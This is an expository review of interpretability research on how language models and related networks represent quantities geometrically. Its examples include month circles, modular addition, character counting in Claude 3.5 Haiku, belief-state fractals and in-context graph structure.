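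This gives us a way to tell a circle made by the task from one made by co-occurrence. Multiplying every number by 14 modulo 113 leaves all the sums valid, so the task doesn't favour counting order around a circle. On circle 14, consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart, with many others between them. For months, which add modulo 12, a circle with neighbours five months apart would work as well as one in calendar order. The main month circles in language models are in calendar order, which co-occurrence predicts and modular addition alone does not. Calendar order could have other causes, though, for instance if questions about the next month are more common than questions about the month five months ahead.

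### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can arrange their inputs in the same circles but use those circles differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives both inputs fixed weights, so it can't multiply one by the other. Both networks learned circular embeddings.

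The network with ordinary attention used the method described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*. The other used what they call the *pizza*, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle. For "four months after November", the points are at 330 and 120 degrees, and their average is (0.18, 0.18), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 45 degrees. The answer, March, is at twice that angle, 90 degrees. The average always points to half the angle of the answer or in the opposite direction, so doubling its angle gives the answer either way. For any one answer, all the averages lie on a line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. To get the answer from the average, the network needs only an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLUs.

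With w = 2πk/p, the two methods give answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. The pizza algorithm fails for "five months after November" because 330 and 150 degrees are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which has no direction. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

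Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention and compared its scores with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of the answers right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

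Varying the network's width and the strength of attention produced sharp transitions between the clock and pizza methods. Some networks used neither and arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. One could also regard the clock and the pizza as versions of a single strategy, since their scores differ by only one factor. A plot of the embeddings would not show which one a network uses.

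### Is the word here, or what is the value?

Correlations in text led the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues to arrange the months in a circle. The researchers use modular addition to show the limits of that explanation. They distinguish two kinds of features. A *presence-coding* feature indicates whether something is true of the input, such as whether a token is the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A *value-coding* feature is a number, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle, that a linear readout can recover.

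On their account, presence-coding features form a shape only if they are correlated and space is limited, while value-coding features can form one without either condition. For example, if a network represents the sine and cosine of an angle because it calculates with them, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

They also trained a small network to predict the direction of one US city from another, such as north-west, using the 1,000 largest cities. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been fitted to, explaining 98 per cent of the variance. When the researchers kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the rest, more than 90 per cent of the dimensions, with their averages, the network was 93 per cent accurate. A modular addition network treated the same way was 94 per cent accurate. Removing only the value-coding directions reduced accuracy to 22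 per cent for the city network and 3 per cent for the modular addition network.

The map is weaker evidence against a statistical cause than the circle of numbers is. All pairs of cities occur together equally often, but a northern city appears more often with the answer "north", so counts of cities and answers contain information about location. In modular addition, even the counts of numbers and answers are uninformative.

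The two definitions also overlap. When months are arranged in a circle, a linear readout can recover both the month and the sine and cosine of its angle. Prieto and colleagues suggest investigating why the circle exists by checking whether its shape matches how often the features are active together.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, an older open language model, represents numbers partly with periodic components. One repeats every ten numbers and so tracks the last digit. It places numbers on a circle where 7 and 97 share the same point, so it can't be used to tell which is larger. The representation also has a component that grows roughly linearly for numbers below 100. Combining a circle with this line gives a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers by using the clock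 method to combine their helices.

These waves have periods that match decimal notation, whereas a question about months would seem to need a period of 12. Engels and colleagues had reported that intervening on the weekday and month circles of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to such questions, which suggested that the models rotate along those circles.

### How Llama adds months

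In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead does ordinary addition first. To find the month five months after November, it calculates 11 + 5 = 16 and then converts 16 to April.

The researchers searched the residual stream for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. At the last token of a month question, just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting month worked in 93 per cent of cases and swapping the number of months in 98 per cent. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but swapping the result worked in 85 per cent of cases. The sum therefore forms in layer 18, slightly more than halfway through the model. The number of months reaches the last token at about layer 15 and the starting month only shortly before the MLP of layer 18, so the model adds them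 almost as soon as both are there. This explains why the sum doesn't form earlier, but not why attention delivers the inputs at those layers.

Swapping results between tasks showed that the result Llama computes for a month question retains the full sum. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question, Llama answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, Llama usually produced 14 or, oddly, 114. Questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15, depending on the sum, though both numbers would have the same position on a 12-month circle.

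Llama's mistakes fit this account. It correctly answered every month question whose sum was at most 12, but only 55 per cent of those with larger sums. Some of the larger-sum questions asked about as many as 24 months ahead, but the reported accuracies imply that Llama correctly answered only about 67 per cent even of those that asked about at most 12 months ahead. A model that rotated around a circle would have no special difficulty going past December. When Llama got a month question wrong, moving the result into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum 63 per cent of the time, so many of the errors must come from converting the sum to a month.

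### Circles with the wrong period

Llama calculates with circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes the calculation as several small sums done in parallel. For 11 + 5, the circle of period 2 gives 1 + 1 = 0, the circle of period 5 gives 1 + 0 = 1, and the circle of period 10 gives 1 + 5 = 6. Together with the results from the larger circles, these identify the answer as 16.

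Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's contribution to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in its MLP. These 28 neurons form a separate group for each period. The table shows Llama's accuracy in per cent after two interventions on this MLP.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81 | 78 | 37 |
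| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92 | 90 | 41 |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93 | 81 | 51 |
| Ordinary addition | 95 | 86 | 24 |

The same few neurons matter for all four tasks. Goodfire suggests that having a limited number of parameters makes a model more likely to reuse components it already has, which is plausible but untested here.

The researchers also changed the positions on these circles to represent a different sum. On average, Llama's answer changed to the corresponding month, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the intervention largely failed on some questions. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The weekday results also made sense only if Monday counted as 5 in one experiment and Saturday as 0 in another, and the researchers chose both numberings after seeing which fitted.

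### What this means for the month circle

If the month circle exists because Llama adds by rotating along it, the circle should be present where the addition happens. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the starting month's token in all layers, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. Engels and colleagues' interventions are compatible with these findings, since changing a point on the circle changes which month the model converts to a number.

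GPT-2 small has weekday and month circles even though it mostly fails at weekday arithmetic, and Llama can do much of this arithmetic without rotating along such circles. Both facts are evidence that these circles come from co-occurrence. The origin of the base-10 circles is less clear. Llama uses them to add, but it may have learned them from how numbers occur in text before it could add.

Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that require counting forwards. They also did not work out how Llama converts 16 to April. The month circle might be useful for that step, since it appears at the last token at about the right time, but it could also be a by-product of preparing to output a month, if the months' output vectors also form a circle. One could test this by moving the months to equal distances from one another in layers 22 to 25, adjusting the readout to match, and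 checking whether Llama makes more mistakes.

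## Counting characters in a line: curved representations in a deployed model

Lines in emails, source code and many other texts break at a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model needs to know how many characters are already on the current line. Unlike months and numbers, this count does not appear in the input as tokens, so the model has to calculate it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, does this.

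One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters. The unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would make 51, so Haiku starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The researchers also rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

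### Counting with attention heads

The attention part of each layer contains several *heads*. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the current token and earlier ones, with weights set by how much it attends to each. Token embeddings encode how many characters each token has, and the heads in layers 0 and 1, the first two, combine these lengths into a character count.

The important heads in layer 0 attend only to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. The share that remains on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens have passed, and an average token has about four characters. One head attends only to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over as many as eight recent tokens. If all its attention is on the newline, its output corresponds to about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. If none of it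 is, at least 12 tokens have passed, and the output corresponds to about 48 characters. The head adjusts this estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

Five heads in layer 0 together explain 93 per cent of the variance in the true count, and 11 heads across layers 0 and 1 explain 97 per cent. The heads in layer 1 do a similar calculation but can also use the estimate from layer 0. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affected the count four times as much as the MLPs did.

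A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count almost perfectly, even though the counts don't lie along a straight line. The average activations for counts 1 to 150 form a curve that twists through six dimensions, which contain 95 per cent of the variance. This curve is the sum of the outputs of several layer 0 heads. Each head's output moves along a nearly straight line, but different heads move at different points in the text. If one head's output changes mostly during the first 20 characters and another's changes in a different direction during the next 20, their sum turns a corner, and several overlapping turns form a smooth bend.

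### Comparing two curves by rotating one

Each newline token represents the width, in characters, of the line it ended. The heads that compute this width are partly different from those that count characters in the current line, and it is unknown how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. The width representations form a second curve, which barely overlaps with the curve for character counts. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the representations of a count and a width is at most about 0.25.

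Haiku compares the two with *boundary heads*. To decide how much to attend to an earlier token, a head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and the earlier token's vector by another, and takes the inner product of the results. In a boundary head, these matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine of almost 1. On a single circle, with count i at the angle iθ and a rotation that adds ε characters, the score for width w would be

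cos((i + ε − w)θ)

The score is highest when w − i = ε, that is, when ε characters remain on the line. The head then attends strongly to the newline, whatever the line width. The calculation resembles the last step of the clock method for modular addition. It wouldn't work if both quantities lay on straight lines, because the score would then be proportional to i × w, which has no peak at a particular difference.

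One boundary head isn't enough, because it can respond almost equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku has groups of about three boundary heads in several layers, and each head in a group has a different ε. A group's outputs sum to a two-dimensional curve along which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Features that respond to an approaching line end appear about a third of the way through the model.

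### Waiting for the next word

Haiku must also compute whether the next word fits on the line. About 90 per cent of the way through the model, activations represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If we plot one against the other, a straight diagonal line separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a score based on a boundary of this kind was higher for a random line break than for a random other position 91 per cent of the time.

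This order of layers partly explains why features form where they do. Haiku has compared the character count with the line width by a third of the way through its layers, but whether to break the line also depends on the next word, which it has to predict first. For the aluminum prompt, the two largest inputs to the feature that predicts the line break were a boundary feature and a feature for saying "aluminum". Similarly, Llama added months almost as soon as both inputs had reached the last token.

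However, finding the two quantities at 90 per cent depth doesn't show where Haiku first combines them. One could look for the earliest layer where it does, then make the next word easier to predict, for instance by repeating a passage. If the decision depends on the predicted word, it should shift along with the layer where that word becomes detectable.

### Why the curve bends

Gurnee and colleagues explain the bends as a trade-off between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would make them easy to distinguish, but would take up 150 dimensions. A straight line needs only one dimension, but neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so the largest counts would need very long vectors. Long vectors don't help much, because each layer rescales activations before using them.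 After rescaling, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees, or 1.2 degrees per count. A curve can keep the vectors at similar lengths and still separate neighbouring counts.

For a simple version of the argument, put 150 counts on a circle, so that there are no ends to deal with. Suppose each count should be similar only to its closest neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the waves that complete one and two cycles. If the desired similarity is very narrow, all five have nearly equal weight, and two counts separated by an angle Δ have the cosine similarity

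(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

The table compares this curve with a plain circle.

| Counts apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Plain circle | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

With vectors of the same length, neighbouring counts are about 1.4 times as far apart in five dimensions as on the plain circle. But as the gap between two counts grows, their similarity drops below zero and then rises again, so counts 75 apart overlap, which serves no purpose. The researchers call this *ringing* and found it in Haiku's average activations, in their probes and in the crosscoder's feature vectors. These weak false matches do little harm because attention converts scores into shares with a function that favours the highest score.

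The same pattern appeared in a simulation. The researchers placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere and made each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. More dimensions or a narrower zone of attraction produced more bending.

The argument shows that ripples are the best way to fit a given set of similarities into few dimensions. It assumes that Haiku needs these similarities, and doesn't derive them from the error in next-token prediction. It also doesn't explain why the curve occupies six dimensions rather than four or ten.

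### Tests that Haiku uses the curve

The researchers deleted the main directions of the count curve in an early layer. This greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Making this change within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Similar interventions on the curve for remaining characters also worked.

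A less direct test used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between "@@" and the newline, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the break. Of 180 two-character strings, most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately. The few that lowered it more were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger effect.

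These tests show that Haiku uses the information in the curve, but they don't show that the bends matter. Replacing one average activation with another would also work if the counts lay on a gentle arc. One could test the trade-off by removing only the fast waves of the curve and keeping the slow ones. If the fast waves provide precision, Haiku should misjudge the count by a few characters but still distinguish short lines from long ones.

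### Ripples from text or from need?

Word co-occurrence also produces ripples, and Karkada and colleagues say their theory explains the rippled curves that Gurnee and colleagues reported. The mathematics of the two explanations is nearly the same. Both start from a table of similarities that depend only on distance, and both keep the table's top eigenvectors, which are waves. In the co-occurrence explanation, the table records how often words appear together, while in the other it describes which counts a model must tell apart.

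Ripples alone are poor evidence for either cause, because neither is necessary for them. Word embeddings have ripples even though no calculation follows. Haiku's character counts also have them, but no word means "42 characters into this line", so these ripples can't be derived from the table of word pairs.

Two details of Haiku's curve fit better with a calculation. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarities become more sharply peaked and the ringing becomes stronger. A theory that gives each word one fixed vector doesn't predict these changes, but they make sense if successive heads refine an estimate. The boundary heads also need a linear map that slides the whole curve along itself. Curves made of waves allow such a map, but rippled curves like those in the simulation generally don't. Waves describe Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of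 principal components. The researchers attribute the gap to Haiku's less precise representation of large counts.

Training two small models on the same prose with different line breaks could distinguish the explanations. In the first model's text, every line would break after the last word that fits. In the second's, each line would break after a random one of the last few words that fit. The counts of word pairs would be almost identical, but the second model would gain less from knowing the exact character count. If the need for precision causes the ripples, the second model's curve should have weaker fast waves. An explanation based only on word pairs predicts no difference.

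A broader statistical theory could include how the probability of a newline depends on the character count, and it would then predict the same difference. The two explanations would be compatible, because the distinctions the model needs to make would themselves be statistics of the text.

### How the instruments affect the picture

The plotted curve may be smoother than the real one. Each point is an average over tokens with the same true count, and if Haiku's estimate of the count is wrong for some of them, the average mixes neighbouring points on the real curve. The probes had a typical error of five characters. If that error came entirely from random errors in Haiku's estimate, averaging would shrink a wave that repeats every 30 characters by about 42 per cent, but one that repeats every 150 by only about 2 per cent.

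Gurnee and colleagues found the curve with a crosscoder. Their first attempt, using probes and interventions, had failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Ten crosscoder features respond to overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35–55 and 45–65, and the ranges become wider at higher counts. Usually two or three features are active at once. The ten features together reproduce the 150 average activations well, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, so the ranges don't seem to result from the choice of dictionary size. Some features also depended on the line width.

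*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives reasons to doubt that dictionaries are always this orderly. In principle, a curve that spans six dimensions needs only six dictionary entries. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, sparse autoencoders came closest to representing each shape this compactly when about four entries were active at a time. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, all five kinds of sparse autoencoder tested needed many more entries per shape than the number of dimensions it spanned.

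It is also hard to tell which entries belong to the same curve, because entries for distant parts of a curve can have very different directions. In a test on colours, weekdays and temperature, grouping entries by similar directions failed, while grouping them by how often they were active together worked better. The test used only three entries per shape. But Engels and colleagues grouped entries by direction when they searched for circles, so their method may partly explain why they found few clear shapes.

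Automatic labels can also make a curve hard to notice. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication on open models, found sparse autoencoder entries that respond most strongly in the middle of a range of positions, as in Haiku. The labels generated for these entries often missed their role in counting.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replace the dictionary with a large set of regions. Their method approximates an activation x in region k as

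x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

where μ_k is the centre of the region, the ten columns of W_k are directions in which activations vary there, and z gives the position along them. They trained it on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with up to 32,000 regions. Each region is flat, so the method can follow a bend only by using several regions. Related regions do tend to be close together. For 61 per cent of the regions tested, at least one of the three nearest had the same theme.

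By magnitude, 96 per cent of an average decomposition was interpretable, compared with 29 per cent for sparse autoencoders. The comparison is uneven because the new method has only two parts to interpret per activation, and the researchers judged the two methods by different criteria. A multiple-choice experiment is more relevant to counting. In Gemma, interventions on the variable tracking the correct answer's position worked about 80 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent when the researchers used the centres alone. The centres were enough for a city's country, continent or language. Position within a list seems to depend on fine variation inside regions, and the same may be true of position within a line, though Shafran and colleagues didn't test their method on character counts.

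### Near and far in a robot-control model

A robot arm reaching for an object faces a similar problem of range and precision. It needs only a rough estimate of the distance during the approach but an accurate one for the grasp. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that MolmoBot, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, represents near and far distances in almost perpendicular directions.

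The researchers fitted one linear probe to distances below 15 cm and another to distances from 15 to 70 cm. They then repeatedly removed the directions one probe used and measured how well the other could still predict distance. Removing 32 directions for far distances reduced the variance explained for those distances from 84 per cent to almost nothing, but left it at 71 per cent for near distances. Removing the near directions instead impaired mainly the predictions for near distances.

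Two related probes each treated all distances outside their own range as equal, and the cosine between their directions was 0.04. This is limited evidence of separation, because two copies of the same probe fitted to different halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.23. A better control fitted the same pair of probes to artificial activations that encoded distance along one direction. Their cosine was then 0.95, so the fitting procedure doesn't by itself produce perpendicular directions. Two other robot models showed the same separation on recordings of real robots, where the researchers used the distance to the eventual grasp position instead.

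The proposed explanation is that a single direction with limited precision can't represent both ranges. This resembles the trade-off for character counts, but the researchers didn't vary the precision to test it. The two directions could also come from different visual cues, for example if the gripper starts to cover the object at close range. Erasure can't distinguish these explanations because it shows only that the two readouts are separable.

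MolmoBot's wrist angle provides clearer evidence of a cause. The joint turns from −172.8 to +172.8 degrees, so its two limits are only about 14 degrees apart, but the part of the model that generates movements represents the angles as an open arc with its ends far apart. This part receives the joint angle as a plain number, which keeps increasing after a full turn. When the researchers overrode the limit in simulation and turned the wrist all the way round, the activations in this part did not return to their starting point. The activations did return in the part that receives only camera images, which look the same after a full turn. Whether the representation is open or closed thus depends on how the angle enters the network.

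## Hidden processes and graphs in the prompt: geometry computed from context

The text so far determines how many characters are on the current line, but it often leaves other things uncertain, such as whether a speaker is joking. In those cases, a model can at best assign probabilities and revise them as it reads. If the data come from an artificial source with known rules, researchers can calculate what these probabilities should be after every token, then predict a shape in activation space before looking for it.

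### Updating a belief

A *hidden Markov process* has a fixed set of states. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and starts again. We can call its three states "zero", "one" and "random", after the token that comes next. An observer who knows the rules but joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1:

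1. In "zero", the process could not have emitted a 1, so this state contributes nothing.
2. In "one", it was certain to emit a 1 and move to "random". This contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 to "random".
3. In "random", it had an even chance of emitting a 1 before moving to "zero". This contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to "zero".

The contributions add up to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 1. Dividing by this total gives new probabilities of 1/3 for "zero", 0 for "one" and 2/3 for "random". If the next token is also 1, the process must have been in "random", so the observer knows it is now in "zero".

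The general rule is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

Here η is the row of probabilities before the token x, and **1** is a column of ones. Entry (i, j) of T^(x) is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

The distribution η is called a *belief state*. Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. Four probabilities correspond to a point in a tetrahedron. Both shapes are examples of a *simplex*. The example process can produce only seven belief states.

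Other processes lead to infinitely many belief states. In Mess3, each of three states emits its own letter (A, B or C) 77 per cent of the time, and the process stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time. If the states start out equally probable, seeing an A changes their probabilities to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Seeing a B next changes them to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), whereas seeing B and then A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). Each letter maps the whole triangle of possible probabilities onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Sequences of two letters give nine smaller triangles and sequences of three give 27, so the belief states form a fractal.

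### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next letter in Mess3 sequences. They then calculated the ideal belief state b for every possible input of up to ten letters and fitted a linear map from the activation a:

b ≈ Wa + c

Applying the map to the last layer's activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also reproduced it on the other 80 per cent. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs collapsed the fitted points to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

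Because W can stretch and shear the activations to fit the triangle, distances and angles in the residual stream need not match those in the triangle.

Mess3 is also an easy case because the belief state and the next-letter probabilities are linear functions of each other. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the A state, and the same holds for B and C. A network that represented only next-letter probabilities would therefore contain the same fractal.

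### Why a belief can be missing from the last layer

Different belief states can predict the same next token. In the process that emits 0, 1 and a random bit in a repeating cycle, an observer who joins partway through and sees "0 1" knows that a random bit comes next and that a 0 must follow it. After "1 0", the next token is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. A network that merged these two belief states would make worse predictions one token later.

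Attention lets later tokens use activations from earlier ones, but only the output matrix uses the last layer's output, to predict the next token. A distinction that doesn't affect this prediction can therefore disappear from the last layer without harm.

To test this, the researchers used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next bit. The regression failed on every individual layer, including the last, but succeeded on the concatenated activations of all layers. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the ideal distances with an R² of 0.95, while distances between next-token predictions gave only 0.31.

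The theory explains from the data alone why one network can drop its belief states from the last layer while the other keeps them. Few other explanations of feature geometry make any prediction about layers. But this one predicts only where information may disappear, not which earlier layers should contain it or that several would be needed. Concatenating the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier.

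Counts of token pairs can't explain this geometry, because no two bits of the process are correlated. The task doesn't fully explain it either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand to solve the same task perfectly, but its belief states are not linearly readable. Training must therefore favour the linear arrangement for some other reason. The 2024 experiments didn't intervene on the belief states, so they don't show whether the network uses each belief state to calculate the next.

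### Separate beliefs about separate parts

If a source consists of 20 independent processes with three states each, a belief about their joint state varies in 3²⁰ − 1 dimensions, or about 3.5 billion. Separate beliefs about each process need only 2 × 20 = 40 dimensions in total.

The shortcut works when the processes are independent. Suppose two processes have two states each, and the probability of being in the first state is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. If they are independent, the four joint probabilities are 0.24, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.14, all of which we can compute from 0.8 and 0.3. But if the processes are always in matching states and both states are equally likely, the joint probabilities are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, while the separate probabilities are both 0.5. Multiplying the separate probabilities would give 0.25 for all four combinations, so they don't capture the correlation.

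Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers learn factored representations* that keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information if the processes start out independent and each token updates the beliefs independently. They call such a representation *factored* and predict that each process will have its own subspace at right angles to the others.

They tested this with three copies of Mess3 and two processes that have four possible outputs each. Each combination of the five outputs was a single token, so the network received 432 different tokens with no indication that each one combined five outputs. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each process vary in 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. A joint representation would have needed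 135 to contain the same share.

The researchers varied one process at a time to compare the subspaces. The five resulting sets of activations needed a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped only slightly.

Networks with 480 dimensions also factored, so a shortage of space doesn't explain this result. Neither does weight decay, which the researchers didn't use. Within each process's subspace, contexts that lead to similar beliefs have overlapping activations, even though the network has plenty of room to make them orthogonal. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, by contrast, the representations of the months became orthogonal once there was enough room.

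The separation begins in the token embeddings, the earliest possible point. The embeddings occupied about 12 dimensions, two for each process with three outputs and three for each process with four. A token determines the current output of every process, so the network can separate the outputs immediately, but it needs earlier tokens to calculate the beliefs. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the theory also predicts the nearly perpendicular curves for character count and line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Deriving this would require showing that the two quantities are independent in the required sense.

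The output layer provides another reason to factor. If the processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, one for each process's output. A transformer's scores are log probabilities plus a shared constant, so a token's score is a sum of five terms. These terms need at most 12 dimensions, however many joint states there are. The factored arrangement may therefore be the simplest for the output matrix to use.

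### When the parts are not independent

The networks also factored when each process in a chain depended on the outputs of those before it. This dependence is compatible with the theorem because the observer can still update each belief separately after seeing the token. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the argument to two agents that respond to each other, proving that if an observer's beliefs about them start out independent, they stay independent after every update.

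Shai and colleagues broke the independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. If a token is very unlikely under one process, it is probably a replacement, so the observer should also give less weight to what it implies about the other four. The observer's beliefs about the processes become correlated, so a factored representation loses information.

At every noise level, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near this arrangement when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly used additional dimensions and made better predictions. The researchers conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads one token at a time, showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

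The network may learn separate beliefs first simply because they account for most of the achievable reduction in error, without gradient descent having a preference for factoring. One could test this by training on a source where modeling the correlations between parts reduces the error more than modeling the parts separately does. If the network still factored first, the evidence for a bias toward factoring would be much stronger.

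### Familiar words on a new graph

In these experiments, the networks learned the rules of a process during training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), instead gave a trained language model, Llama-3.1-8B, a structure that existed only in the prompt. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid, then generated text by stepping repeatedly from a word to one of its neighbours. The model had to continue the sequence.

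The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. The text was generated by a walk on a grid of words, and with enough context, the words at layer 26 of 32 formed a matching grid. It was wider in the middle, where the walk visited words more often. When the prompt instead contained pairs of neighbouring words from a ring, the words formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as in the graph used to generate the prompt.

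The context length at which this happens depends on the size of the grid. The model's accuracy improved slowly at first and then much faster, and the context length at the turning point grew as a power of grid size. Park, Lee and colleagues compare this to percolation, in which a network suddenly becomes connected once it has enough links, though they call the analogy loose. Copying can't explain the curve, because the accuracy of a model that only needed to have seen the current word once before would rise fastest at the start. On a ring of 50 words, such a model would find the current word earlier in the context 87 per cent of the time after 100 words.

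To measure the arrangement, they used the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of words that are neighbours on the graph:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The energy decreased with more context and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy rose sharply. The energy would be zero if all words had the same activation, but the plots and the model's accuracy show that they don't. The patterns with the next lowest energy are smooth waves over the graph. On a ring of ten words, a wave of fixed total size has an energy of 0.38 if it goes around once and 1.38 if it goes around twice. The researchers prove that if activations minimise the energy while keeping enough variation, their first principal components are exactly these smoothest waves.

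The mathematics is nearly the same as in the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues. Neighbours on the graph often appear next to each other in the prompt, and the smoothest waves determine the shape. But here the statistics come from the prompt rather than the training data.

The proof doesn't show that Llama searches for a low-energy arrangement. If a layer adds some of the previous word's vector to the current one, each word's vector moves, on average, towards those of its neighbours on the graph. Suppose each word on a ring of ten takes the average of its own vector and those of its two neighbours. The wave that goes once around the ring keeps 87 per cent of its size, the wave that goes around twice keeps 54 per cent, and the rest keep at most 33 per cent. If the vectors started out unrelated, one such step would make a ring stand out. The model might therefore produce the shape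 without inferring the graph as a whole.

Interventions suggest that the shape has some effect on the output. When the researchers moved the last word's activation to another word's position along two principal components, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that word in 61 per cent of cases on the ring and 57 per cent on the grid. Using three components raised these figures to 77 and 68 per cent, compared with 17 and 16 per cent for a random change.

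### What remains of the old geometry

Engels and colleagues found that models already represent the weekdays as a circle in calendar order. Park, Lee and colleagues placed the seven names on a ring in a shuffled order in the prompt. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. With enough context, the model's predictions mostly followed the new order.

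The prompt therefore added a second arrangement and left the first in place. Anyone who looked only at the first two principal components would have missed the second one. The case of "May" is different, because context moves that word towards its position on an existing circle.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the grid experiment and found that models often could not use the new representations flexibly. For some combinations of model and graph, the arrangement appeared early and then deteriorated with more context.

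### Belief states in language models

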